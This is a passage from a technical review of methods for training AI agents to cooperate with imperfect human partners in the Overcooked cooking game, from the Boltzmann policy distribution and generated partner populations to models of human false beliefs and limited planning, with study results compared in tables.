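Keeping the partner's policy fixed throughout a game can matter even for an AI that remembers nothing. Suppose an AI cook and its partner meet head-on in a corridor. If the partner steps back with probability 0.3 at every timestep, an AI that never steps back gets through after about three timesteps on average. If 30% of partners always step back and the rest never do, the same AI is stuck for the whole game in 70% of games. The chance that the partner steps back at the first timestep is the same in both cases, but an AI that trains in the second case has a strong reason to learn to give way.

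Laidlaw and Dragan tested their agents with human proxies in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, playing 1,000 episodes from each assignment of starting positions. As in the earlier study, the best response to a clone scored higher than self-play and the clone in every kitchen. Agents trained for Boltzmann rationality tended to do poorly, and those trained with the BPD did better in all three kitchens. The BPD-trained agents came close to the clone-trained agent, though they did not outperform it in Forced Coordination.

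This comparison probably favours the clone-trained agent. Its training partner, the clone, is the same kind of network as the proxy, and both learned from recordings of the same group of players. Carroll and colleagues say that the clone is "in all likelihood" closer to the proxy than to a real person. With real people, the BPD agent might therefore do better relative to the clone-trained agent than it did here.

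It is less clear why the BPD agent beat the one trained for Boltzmann rationality. It may have learned to cope with habitual mistakes, or it may have benefited just from meeting many different partners. Training another agent with equally varied partners whose habits do not come from the BPD could help separate these explanations, but Laidlaw and Dragan do not report such a test. Carroll and colleagues considered a similar explanation for their own result, that a clone exposes the AI to a wider range of situations whether or not the clone resembles people. They thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training should also have widened the range but did not solve the problem.

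### Why did memory not help?

Laidlaw and Dragan trained AI agents with and without memory of a person's past actions and found little difference between their scores. This surprised them because the BPD can learn a person's habits from those actions, so one would expect an agent that remembers them to be a better partner.

An agent can always ignore its memory, so with perfect training, memory could not lower its average score with partners drawn from the BPD. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that training may have been too difficult. In their first attempt, PPO had to learn how to use the whole history, and it did not perform well. They had already trained a recurrent network (an LSTM) to predict the simulated cooks, and they then gave its internal summary of the game to the AI as an extra input. This made training much more stable, but it still took twice as many iterations.

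The summary may also have been misleading. Like the transformer, the recurrent network learned from games in which both cooks had the same habits, so it may treat the AI's own moves as evidence about the person.

Another possibility is that one robust policy is enough in these kitchens. In *Who Needs to Know?*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) call two partner policies *strategically equivalent* if they have the same set of best responses, which means the AI doesn't need to tell them apart. A driver, for example, needs to know which side of the road other people use, but not where they are going. Memory can improve the AI's choices only if it helps the AI distinguish partners who require different responses.

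Even then, the gain may be small. Suppose the AI meets its partner ten times in a narrow passage. Half of all partners always go clockwise, and the rest always go anticlockwise. Going the same way as the partner earns 1 point, going the opposite way earns 0, and waiting for the partner to pass earns 0.8. Without memory, the AI does best by waiting every time, for a total of 8. With memory, it can wait once, see which way the partner goes and then go the same way, for a total of 9.8. But if waiting earned 0.98, the totals would be 9.8 without memory and 9.98 with it, a gain of only 0.18.

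Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, provide some evidence on how much the original kitchens require adaptation. They trained ten agents separately by self-play and then paired them with one another. They also trained ten more agents that began their practice games in situations taken from games between different agents. These agents still practised only with copies of themselves, so they had no opportunity to agree on conventions with the others. The average scores in the three kitchens that Laidlaw and Dragan used were:

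| Kitchen | Ordinary training, with own copy | Ordinary training, with other agents | Varied starts, with own copy | Varied starts, with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |

In Forced Coordination, practice in unfamiliar situations removed nearly all of the loss from changing partners. Cramped Room had almost no loss to begin with. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in these kitchens come from agents reaching situations they have never seen, rather than from incompatible conventions. These results fit the idea that one robust policy is enough, though the fit is weaker in Coordination Ring, where a gap of 71 points remained. The results also come from pairs of competent AI agents, which may differ from one another less than people do.

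The scores also varied widely between pairs. In Coordination Ring, the scores of ordinary agents playing with one another had a standard deviation of 72 points. Laidlaw and Dragan's confidence intervals cover variation between episodes but not between training runs, so small differences between their agents, including those with and without memory, could be due to a lucky or unlucky training run.

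The human proxy may also make memory look less useful than it is. A clone without memory imitates the average player. If half of the recorded players always go clockwise in the passage and half always go anticlockwise, the clone will choose a direction at random each time. In the example above, the AI then does best by waiting at every meeting, and scores 8 with or without memory. The clone reproduces mistakes that all the players make, but it largely loses the habits that distinguish one player from another, which an AI would need memory to learn.

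An AI with memory can learn to treat partners differently in the same kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* describes an agent with a recurrent network that acted differently depending on its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the upper pot needs one more onion and the right-hand pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the nearer, right-hand pot, apparently relying on the partner to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to fill the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. The study found that the partner's skill affected the agent's actions in all five kitchens, but did not measure how much this adaptation changed the score.

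A fairly simple experiment, which Laidlaw and Dragan do not report, could narrow down the explanations. Their two agents could play with new simulated cooks from the BPD, who do have individual habits. If memory helped with these cooks, the proxy would be the likely reason it did not help before. If not, the training or the kitchens would be the more likely reason.

### Do proxy scores carry over to people?

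Laidlaw and Dragan did not test their agents with live people. They justify using the proxy by saying that, in the earlier study, agents' scores with it correlated well with their scores with people. That evidence came from only three types of trained agent in five kitchens, and the agents' scores differed less with people than with the proxy.

Two studies from 2026 scored more agents with both proxies and people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared seven training methods in all five kitchens, first with behaviour-cloned proxies and then with 40 people, who each played 35 one-minute games. The same method came first in every kitchen with both kinds of partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* tested six methods with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The method with the highest average score with proxies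 also did best with people.

So a proxy can identify a clear winner. But neither study included an agent trained with the BPD, and agreement about first place does not show that a proxy can correctly rank two agents with similar scores, such as the BPD agent and the clone-trained agent. In both studies the winner was also the new method the researchers were proposing, and a method with a large enough lead will come first on almost any reasonable test.

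Other researchers are less confident about simulated partners in general. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that whether rankings obtained with artificial partners hold for people "is rarely tested directly", and sets out a study with 100 participants to test this for its own agents.

Good results with other AI agents are particularly weak evidence that an agent will work well with people. In experiments by Gessler and colleagues, separately trained self-play agents worked together almost perfectly in the Cramped Room kitchen. Yet McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, found that a self-play agent in a replica of that kitchen delivered about 7.5 soups per episode with a copy of itself and substantially fewer with people.

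People also do things that a proxy rarely does. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, including the one trained with a clone. When they put plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents stopped making progress. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down. A clone of ordinary play rarely creates this situation, so an agent can score well with the clone and still fail with a person who does.

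Researchers can also check the proxy itself more carefully. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) did this for Hanabi, a cooperative card game. It tested how well its proxies predicted moves in games left out of their training data. It also compared the proxies' general style of play in 50,000 simulated games with that in a large collection of human games, and found nearly identical results on two measures. But the proxies were playing with one another, and a person may behave differently with an unfamiliar AI.

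### People adapt to the AI

The simulated cooks work well with partners who share their habits, so the AI may learn to copy each cook's habits. That would work less well with a person whose habits suit a different kind of partner. The cooks' policies are also fixed, so the AI never learns that its own behaviour can change what a person does.

McDonald and Gonzalez had 23 people play 20 episodes each with the same fixed agent. Over time, people delivered more of the soups themselves and left more of the other work to the agent, although the pair's total score stayed about the same. Pairs of people, by contrast, improved steadily. A proxy with a fixed policy could match the score of the human-AI pairs without reproducing the change in who did what.

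In other tasks, adaptation greatly affects the score. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Overcooked in which two cooks must choose the same recipe out of three without talking. Existing agents succeeded about 95% of the time with simulated partners that stuck to one recipe, but only 35% to 56% of the time with simulated partners that adapted to them. The best of these agents, at 56%, then played with 25 people and succeeded in 52% of episodes. For this agent, tests with adaptive partners came close to the human result, while tests with fixed partners greatly overestimated it.

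When both partners try to be flexible, they can fail because neither commits to a recipe or because each switches to what the other was just doing. An AI trained with the BPD would not have encountered these failures.

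## How else can an AI prepare for imperfect partners without human data?

Most researchers who train AI partners without human recordings don't explicitly model human error. They build a set of artificial partners, train the AI to do well with all of them, and hope that a real person will resemble some of them closely enough. The artificial partners still have to be imperfect, because an AI that has practised only with experts tends to fail with anyone else. The methods differ mainly in where the imperfections come from.

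### Half-trained partners

The simplest way to get unskilled partners is to use agents that haven't finished training. In *fictitious co-play*, Strouse and colleagues train 32 agents by self-play, each starting from a different random network. They save three snapshots of each agent: before any training, when it earns half of its final reward, and at the end. The AI then trains with these 96 fixed partners, one per episode. The separate training runs should produce partners with different conventions, such as which way to walk round a loop, and the snapshots add different levels of skill.

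The two earlier snapshots mattered much more than the number of agents. Without them, deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human proxy and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. Increasing the number of agents from 4 to 32 raised deliveries with the proxy from 8.4 to 10.6, and using 128 agents raised them only to 10.8.

A snapshot is a fixed policy, so it repeats its mistakes, as a cook drawn from the BPD does. But its mistakes are those of a partly trained neural network. An untrained network chooses actions almost at random, which few people do once they know the rules. Such partners may still be useful. Strouse and colleagues note that people rarely move, and that agents trained only with competent partners have never encountered this. An AI that has practised with unskilled cooks has at least learned to keep working while its partner stands still.

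Strouse and colleagues tested the agents with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games. People delivered more soup with the fictitious co-play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a behaviour clone (p < 0.001 in each case). They also preferred it to the clone-trained agent, though this result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). The clone-trained agent was a weak baseline, however, because its clone learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen, whereas Carroll and colleagues trained theirs on about eight.

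### Rewarding variety

Separate training runs may still produce similar cooks. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, therefore pay the partners to differ. At every step, an agent in the population receives the task reward plus a bonus of

−α log π̄(a | s),

where π̄ is the average of all the agents' policies in that situation and α sets the size of the bonus (it is unrelated to the concentration α of the BPD). An agent earns more for an action that the population rarely takes. On average, the bonus equals α times the entropy of π̄, so the population's average policy is trained towards the same objective that defines the maximum-entropy policy. Roughly speaking, Boltzmann rationality describes this population as a whole, while its members are free to differ.

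The agents can earn this bonus without differing from one another, though. Suppose two agents come to a fork. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, their average policy is half and half, with an entropy of 0.69. If both toss a coin every time, the average policy and the bonus are the same. The method therefore rewards fresh noise as much as consistent habits, whereas the BPD distinguishes the two with its concentration parameter.

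Zhao and colleagues started from a measure that does make the distinction, because it includes the average KL divergence between pairs of agents. They replaced it with the entropy of the average policy, which they prove is a lower bound on the original measure. They made the change because KL divergence has no upper limit, which can destabilise training, and because the number of pairs grows with the square of the population size.

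*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* later measured how much of the variety in such populations comes from differences between agents, by subtracting each agent's own randomness. Over the five standard kitchens, the figure was 0.34 for a maximum-entropy population and 0.31 for a fictitious co-play population, with eight agents in each, so the bonus seems to have made the agents only slightly more different from one another. In Forced Coordination, the maximum-entropy population was less varied (0.20 against 0.28), and two of its members were almost identical.

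Zhao and colleagues also rank the partners by how badly the AI currently does with them and choose the difficult ones more often. This moves the objective from the average score towards the worst score. A best response to the BPD maximises the average, which makes sense if the simulated population contains each kind of cook in realistic proportions. Nobody claims that a handful of agents trained to be different has those proportions, so guarding against low scores with the most difficult partners is a reasonable alternative. In tests with human proxies, the AI did worse without either the bonus or the ranking.

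When paired with live players recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, the agent had the highest average score across the five kitchens, ahead of fictitious co-play and about level with pairs of people. It had practised with a population of five, while the fictitious co-play agent had practised with ten. Zhao and colleagues took the scores for self-play and population-based training with human partners from the 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues.

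*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) looks for conventions that are incompatible with one another. It rewards agents for scoring badly with the rest of the population while scoring well with their own copies. An agent could earn this reward by recognising a stranger and sabotaging the game, so the method adds another type of practice game to discourage sabotage. In a study with 25 people, its agent was the only one with which players delivered more soup (p = 0.045) than with an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25 soups.

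### Partners who want something else

All the partners described so far try to score points, with varying success. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows how training with only such partners can fail, using a kitchen called Distant Tomato. Players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away. All the agents in a fictitious co-play population learned to make only onion soup. An AI trained with them ignored a partner who was fetching tomatoes and put onions in the same pot, which ruined the soup.

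Yu and colleagues' method, *hidden-utility self-play*, gives each simulated partner a hidden reward. The partner trains to maximise this reward alongside a second agent that maximises the real one. Training aims for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies from which neither agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The hidden reward is a weighted sum of events, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup, with weights drawn at random. One partner might be rewarded for handling tomatoes, and another penalised for touching dishes. They discard partners that produce similar numbers of each event, and fill half of the final pool of 36 with ordinary partners from a maximum-entropy population.

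They justify the approach with a lemma. For any fixed policy π, there is a hidden reward for which the game has an equilibrium where the partner plays π. The simplest case is when π always takes the same action in the same situation. The hidden reward can then be 1 whenever the partner does what π would do and 0 otherwise, so following π earns the partner the maximum at every step, whatever the AI does. For example, the commuter who always takes the slow route A perfectly maximises a reward for taking route A.

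If π involves chance, a hidden reward of zero everywhere explains it, because the partner is then indifferent between all policies. But that reward explains every other policy equally well. The lemma therefore guarantees that a suitable reward exists, but not that knowing it would help predict what the partner will do.

Whether a partner's behavior comes from bias or preference hardly matters for cooperation, because the AI's expected score depends on the real reward and the partner's policy, not on the reasons behind that policy. Suppose one cook fetches tomatoes because he likes them, and another because he wrongly believes that tomato soup earns more. If they behave identically, the AI's best response to both is the same, so it doesn't need to know which cook it is working with. A simulated partner that is rewarded for walking into a wall can therefore still be good practice, even though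 it may be absurd to say that a real Overcooked player wants to do so.

A theorem in the same paper extends the lemma to whole populations. For any margin ε, however small, there is a distribution over hidden rewards for which an AI trained with the resulting partners scores within ε of the best possible average with real people. The theorem does not specify that distribution, and Yu and colleagues choose theirs by drawing random weights.

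The equivalence holds only for people who do not adapt, since the lemma is about fixed policies. It also fails when circumstances change, because the cook who likes tomatoes will probably look for them in the next kitchen, while the mistaken cook may switch to onions as soon as he sees the scores. And if the AI is supposed to give people what they want, it should give tomato soup only to the cook who likes tomatoes.

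Hidden rewards can produce partners who lose far more points than those the BPD produces. For example, a cook devoted to tomatoes could be extremely rare under the BPD at the temperature Laidlaw and Dragan used, but random reward weights can make such a cook common. However, someone has to write the list of events that the weights apply to, and a habit that no combination of those events rewards will appear only by accident.

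Yu and colleagues tested the method with scripted partners whose behaviour was absent from the training pool. In the Distant Tomato kitchen, with a partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, their agent averaged 278 points, while the three rival agents averaged between 16 and 23. With learned models of real players in onion-only kitchens, their agent scored clearly higher than its rivals in one kitchen and about the same as the best rival in two others.

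The results with 60 live players followed the same pattern. In a kitchen with several recipes and three pots, people averaged 383 points with the hidden-utility agent and 317 to 324 with the others. In Distant Tomato, the hidden-utility agent was the only one that added tomatoes to a partner's half-filled pot of tomatoes, doing so 1.4 times per game. This flexibility did little harm when people preferred onions, since its score of 340 was within the range of the other agents. In the three onion-only kitchens, however, it did better than the others only in Counter Circuit. Simulated preferences seem to help most when the task gives people choices they may have preferences about.

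### GAMMA, a generator of partners

All these methods produce a limited list of partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, which trains a network that can produce new ones. Of these methods, GAMMA works most like the BPD. In both, a network turns a list of random numbers z, drawn from a normal distribution, into a simulated partner, and the AI practises with a new one in each episode.

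What differs is how the network learns. Liang and colleagues first record games, for example 100,000 games between members of an existing population. They then train two networks together. The *encoder* reads a recorded game and estimates which z could have produced it, and the *decoder* uses that z to predict the player's actions. Training maximises

(average log-probability of the recorded actions) − β × D(encoder's estimate of z ‖ normal distribution).

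Here β weights the second term, which keeps the estimates close to the distribution that later supplies new partners. GAMMA uses this objective to learn the policies, without using reward at that stage. Laidlaw and Dragan first train their policy network on reward and variety, and only then use an objective of the same form to work out which z fits the person they are watching.

As a result, the two networks differ in what determines how often a habit appears. If a fifth of the recorded commuters take route A, about a fifth of the commuters produced by a well-trained GAMMA generator will take it too, even if it takes an hour longer. Under the BPD, the share who take route A depends on how much longer it takes. GAMMA can therefore reproduce a very inefficient habit that is in the recordings, but it will usually miss a natural, only slightly inefficient habit that isn't.

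GAMMA's decoder also receives the player's own history during the episode, so a simulated partner can behave differently after different events. A cook drawn from the BPD acts only on the present state. GAMMA's z has 16 numbers, compared with 1,000 for the BPD.

Liang and colleagues built a kitchen called Multi-strategy Counter, where players can make onion or tomato soup. The diverse-conventions population never learned to use tomatoes there, because pairing an onion cook with a tomato cook can leave the game in a state that neither player can recover from. The generator learned from recordings of that population, so it did not use tomatoes either.

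They then compared nine agents in games with 80 people. In the table, "direct" means the AI practised with the original partners, and "GAMMA" means it practised with partners from a generator trained on the original ones.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
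| Diverse conventions | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human recordings | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Maximum-entropy population and human recordings | – | 91 | – | 93 |

The generator raised the score for every simulated population, although the gain for the maximum-entropy population in Counter Circuit was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The results were mixed with human recordings alone, probably because a few dozen games are not enough to train a generator from scratch.

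The method in the last row uses the recordings more efficiently. Liang and colleagues train the generator on simulated play, adjust it with the human games, and then use the encoder to find which values of z those games correspond to. They draw new partners from a normal distribution centred on the average of these values, so the AI practises mostly with simulated cooks who resemble the recorded people. This gave the highest scores in both kitchens, but in Multi-strategy Counter the lead over the AI trained with a simple clone was not significant (p = 0.43). One of the other p-values is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is hard to reconcile with 80 players. The analysis probably treated many observations from the same person as independent, so the modest gaps deserve some caution.

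The table also shows that people scored far more with the agent trained on a clone of human play than with the one trained by fictitious co-play, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues found. Liang and colleagues used eight self-play agents instead of 32, and their clone had more human games to learn from. Which approach scores higher seems to depend a good deal on how much effort goes into each.

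### Learning about a partner over several games

Laidlaw and Dragan found little benefit from giving their AI a memory of the current game. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) lets the AI use whole previous games with the same partner. Training starts with 36 partners from hidden-utility self-play and an agent trained as the best response to each. A transformer receives up to five past games with one partner and a new situation, and learns to predict what that partner's best-response agent would do. With a new partner, the transformer starts with no past games and receives each game after it ends, without any change to the network.

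Like the transformer that makes forecasts with the BPD, CooT learns from simulated partners and uses the history to infer who the partner is. But the BPD's transformer predicts the person's next action, while CooT's outputs the AI's own next action without first forecasting the partner's.

This shortcut works less well when the AI is still unsure about its partner. In the earlier example of a narrow passage, where half of all partners go each way, waiting for the partner to pass earns 0.8 points. Each best response was trained with a partner whose direction never varies, so none of them waits. An AI that has learned to imitate them will guess at the first meeting and earn 0.5 points on average. The loss is small if the AI then has many more meetings in which to use what it saw.

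Wang and colleagues tested CooT with simulated partners that had other hidden rewards. It averaged 69 points across five kitchens, compared with 56 for the ordinary hidden-utility agent. In Coordination Ring it had no advantage, scoring 38 points to the other agent's 41, but in a version of that kitchen with several recipes it scored 46 to 29. Most of its improvement came within the first 15 games with a new partner. When the researchers swapped one partner for another without warning, it recovered within six games.

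Two other methods that summarise past games as a short latent vector did worse than the hidden-utility agent, with averages of 40 and 36. Liang and colleagues had similar trouble when they gave their AI the partner's z. It learned faster at first but got worse with further training. Together with Laidlaw and Dragan's result, this suggests that the difficulty is often in training an agent to use information about its partner, even when it has that information.

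In one study, 36 people each played eight consecutive rounds in Coordination Ring with each of four agents. The average scores were 63.5 with CooT, 53.0 with the maximum-entropy agent, 51.0 with a plain imitation of the best responses, and 40.5 with the hidden-utility agent. Half of the participants chose CooT as the best partner. CooT's 10.5-point lead over the maximum-entropy agent is tentative, since the stated uncertainty was ±9.5 for CooT and ±5.1 for the maximum-entropy agent. Participants rated the two almost equally for adaptivity, at 3.1 and 2.9 respectively.

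### Blocked squares, missing skills and new kitchens

Other work from 2026 still trains the AI with varied partners but creates the variety in new ways. Kang and colleagues penalise a simulated partner for coming near a chosen state of the game, such as standing on a particular square. The partner has to find another way to do its job, which makes its behaviour distinctive. The AI spends half of its training with such partners and half with copies of itself, and it is not told which state its partner is avoiding.

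Some states are harmless to avoid, but a cook who can never pick up a plate is useless. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate how much value the pair would lose if a given state s were blocked, and choose states with

P(block s) ∝ exp(−β × lost value),

raising β from 0 to 1 during training. This is the same exponential weighting that the BPD applies to habits: the more a quirk costs, the less often it appears. The quirks themselves are much simpler. A cook drawn from the BPD may have a different habit in every situation, whereas Kang and colleagues usually got the best results by blocking one state at a time and letting the partner play as well as it could otherwise.

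In Counter Circuit, separately trained agents scored 168 when paired with one another if their training used the weighting, compared with 119 if all states were equally likely to be blocked and 38 without blocked partners. This is some indirect support for weighting errors by how damaging they are, although it comes from games between AI agents. In the study with 40 live players, this method came first in every kitchen. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for smooth coordination. Kang and colleagues report the human scores only relative to each kitchen's self-play score.

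A partner may also lack a skill altogether. *PopGen* (2026), which generates populations that differ in what the partners do, tests its agent with cooks who do only part of the job. With a partner that fills and starts the pot but never serves, the agent served 8.1 soups per episode and put almost no onions in the pot. With one that serves but never fetches an onion, it put in 5.2 onions and left the serving to its partner.

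A self-play agent could not switch to the tasks its partner left undone. With partners who only served, it never touched an onion, so no soup was made. With a partner who filled the pot but did not start it, it picked up a dish 22 times per episode and served nothing, apparently because it had never needed to start a pot itself. Even the *PopGen* agent managed only 0.7 soups with that partner. These partners make systematic errors in a pure form, and a human onlooker would see the right response within seconds. However, the scripted cooks are far more rigid than any person, and none of these figures come from games with live players.

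*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* varies the kitchen as well as the partner. Its method, CECP (cross-environment co-play), trains several self-play agents on a stream of randomly generated kitchens, saves early, middle and late snapshots of them, and then trains the AI on more kitchens with these snapshots as partners. The final AI never trained in the five standard kitchens, but on average it scored higher in them than agents trained specifically for each one, both with other AI agents and with human proxies as partners. In 100 other unseen kitchens, the agents trained on a single kitchen failed almost completely.

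Variation in both respects seems necessary. In a simpler task, two agents had to meet at one of two goals. An agent trained on varied goals but only with copies of itself earned about half as much as the CECP agent when tested with new goals and a new partner.

In games with 73 people in two of the standard kitchens, CECP scored significantly higher than all five alternatives, though the paper gives the scores only in a chart. Players also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. Training each CECP agent took three billion timesteps, 60 times what the BPD needed for one kitchen. But unlike CECP, the BPD has to be retrained whenever the kitchen changes.

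### A partner, but no forecast

If the only goal is an AI that cooks well with strangers, these methods have better evidence behind them than the BPD, because most of them have passed a test with live people and the BPD has not. However, they usually lack a *prior*, a statement of how likely each way of behaving is, which one could use to predict a person's next action.

In principle, any pool of partners can serve as a prior. An observer gives each partner a starting probability and updates it with Bayes' rule as the person acts. The difficulty is choosing those starting probabilities. The table shows what determines how common each imperfection is in the simulated population.

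| Method | Source of imperfection | What sets how common it is |
|---|---|---|
| BPD | Any departure from the best policy | The return it loses, and the base distribution |
| Fictitious co-play | Unfinished training | Which snapshots the researchers keep |
| Maximum-entropy population | A bonus for unusual actions | The size of the bonus, then how badly the AI does with each partner |
| Hidden-utility self-play | A private goal | Random weights on events, then filtering |
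| GAMMA | Whatever is in the recorded games | Its frequency in the recordings |
| State blocking | Avoidance of a state | The value lost by avoiding it |

If the fictitious co-play pool were used as a prior over people's behaviour, it would imply that one person in three plays like an untrained network. This is false, but training an AI with such partners is harmless and even useful. The populations are designed to cover what people might do, which is a much weaker requirement than getting the proportions right.

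A small pool has another weakness. Suppose a player has a habit to which all 36 policies in the pool give a probability of 0.001. Each repetition then adds 6.9 to the total from which cross-entropy is averaged, and the hundredth repetition is as surprising as the first, because Bayes' rule can only redistribute belief among the policies already there. The BPD, as defined, includes every policy, so its forecast for the habit would rise. (The network that approximates it may leave some policies out.)

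GAMMA comes closest to being an exception. It has all the parts needed for forecasting: a distribution over z, a decoder that gives action probabilities, and an encoder that estimates z from play. Liang and colleagues use it to generate partners, but do not report how well it predicts people. If it were trained on simulated play alone, its prior would still reflect the arbitrary mix of agents in the simulated population.

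Two of the 2026 methods train the AI to make predictions to help it learn. The agent of Kang and colleagues predicts its partner's actions, and removing this part lowered its score with other AI agents in Counter Circuit from 168 to 142. The CECP agent predicts the next state of the whole kitchen, including where its partner will move. With live players, its predictions of the partner's movement were right more often than chance, and more so for players who scored well. Chance is a weak baseline here, because one of the five options was to stay put, which people do more than half the time in the older recordings. A model that always predicted no movement would probably beat chance too. The researchers add that the network learns a partner's broad skill rather than detailed intentions.

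No study described here compares its agent with one trained on the BPD. Yu and colleagues cite Laidlaw and Dragan's paper as a model of human irrationality but do not include it among their baselines. *CooT* compares its agent with many others, but not with one trained on the BPD. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) had 30 people play with its own agent, a maximum-entropy agent and GAMMA. Laidlaw and Dragan compared the BPD with self-play and behaviour cloning, but not with fictitious co-play, which had appeared the year before.

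Published scores don't allow a fair comparison of these methods, because the same method can score very differently when different researchers train it. When Yu and colleagues retrained fictitious co-play with a larger budget, it scored 161 with learned human models in Coordination Ring, where the best published score for any method had been 107. A fair comparison would have to train the AI in the same way with each kind of partner, then measure how well it cooperates. For any pool of partners that can be turned into a prior, it would also have to measure how well that prior predicts the recorded human games.

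## Can a model explain why people err, and does that help?

A woman delivers post in an office building. The shortest way to the last office is along a corridor that builders closed and have since reopened. Nobody told her it had reopened, so she still walks the long way round. After four detours, the BPD predicts a fifth, but it has no information about why she takes them.

A model that includes the cause of the error would represent her as someone who acts sensibly on a false belief. Suppose one person in ten believes the corridor is blocked and always goes round. The others know it is open and take the detour with probability 0.12, as Boltzmann rationality would predict. The table compares this model's forecasts of another detour with the BPD's, using the earlier settings of α = 0.2 and k = 2. The figures are made up for illustration.

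| Model | First delivery | After four detours | After someone shows her the open corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPD | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| False-belief model | 0.21 | Over 0.99 | 0.12 |

The BPD updates only on her actions, so it cannot use the fact that someone has shown her the corridor. It will start to adjust once she has walked through the corridor.

The models' predictions also differ for other places. On her way back, she reaches the same corridor from the far end. The false-belief model gives a probability close to 1 that she will go round again, because her belief is about the corridor. For the BPD this is a new situation, so its forecast starts again at about 0.20 unless the policy's return or the neural network links the two choices. She may have thought the corridor was closed because she saw a yellow sign that the builders forgot to take down. A model that includes this reason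 would predict that she avoids every corridor with a yellow sign, even ones she has never reached before.

Knowing the cause of an error also helps in choosing how to respond. Telling her that the corridor is open will work if she falsely believes it is closed, but probably not if she likes the view on the longer route. Some recent robots use this kind of reasoning. In *MindHelper* (2026), a robot stays silent about a person's false belief until the belief prevents him from finishing his task. For example, when a man cannot find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator. The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) estimates which objects a person has wrong beliefs about, and a language model then selects the objects that matter for the person's task.

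### False beliefs about how the world works

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a general method for inferring such beliefs from behaviour. They use soft value iteration, but average an action's value over the next states the person expects instead of the ones that would really follow. The person is then modelled as nearly optimal in the world she imagines. Using tasks whose rewards are known, the algorithm searches for the imagined world that makes her recorded actions most probable.

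The algorithm can't reliably infer a person's beliefs about the controls from one task. If she is heading for a single target, it can explain everything she does by assuming she believes that every button leads there. Reddy and colleagues therefore record the same person on several tasks, since one set of beliefs has to explain them all. They can also restrict those beliefs to outcomes that some action could really produce. In their continuous tasks, they still used at most seven free parameters for the beliefs, and they say that using more would require better ways of ruling out false explanations. They assume that the beliefs stay fixed, which is reasonable for someone who has practised but still finds the controls unintuitive.

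They first tested the method on simulated people. One steered a moving point towards a target as if objects had no inertia, so it kept overshooting. The algorithm correctly inferred this false belief about inertia.

In the study with real people, 12 participants played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player uses three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The algorithm found that their actions made more sense in a slower version of the game. Of the seven physical settings it could vary, game speed mattered by far the most.

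Reddy and colleagues then used the inferred belief to help the players. When a player pressed a button, the computer worked out what the player expected to happen and fired whichever thruster would come closest to producing that result in the real game. Each player played 45 episodes with this help and 45 without it, in varying order. They landed successfully more often and crashed less often with help (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

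This is good evidence that the model was useful, but weaker evidence that it found the cause of the players' errors. Players with slow reactions might also behave as if the game ran slowly. The study's players made 18 actions per minute without help and 84 with it. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which could make the game easier whatever the player believed. The study didn't compare the assistant with one that only slowed the spacecraft down.

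The inferred belief was also common to the players. The computer helped each participant using a model fitted to earlier participants' games, and a model fitted afterwards to the participant's own games gave the same result. The BPD is instead meant for cases where people make different mistakes and the observer has to find out which ones a particular person makes.

### Limited planning

People can also make mistakes because they stop thinking too soon. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, model this with a planning algorithm that can stop at any point and give its best answer so far. A *budget* b sets how long it runs. The model then averages over budgets:

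P(a | s) = Σ_b P(b | person) × P(a | s, b)

The free parameters are the probabilities of the different budgets for each person or group, and any unknown rewards. The calculation takes little compute because a run with the longest budget also produces the results for every shorter one.

Jacob and colleagues explain the advantage using a maze agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. In a second version of the maze, the route to the orange star is the same length but harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star instead. Boltzmann rationality cannot account for this change, because each route has the same true value in both mazes. A limited budget explains the change and suggests that a hint at the start of the route would help.

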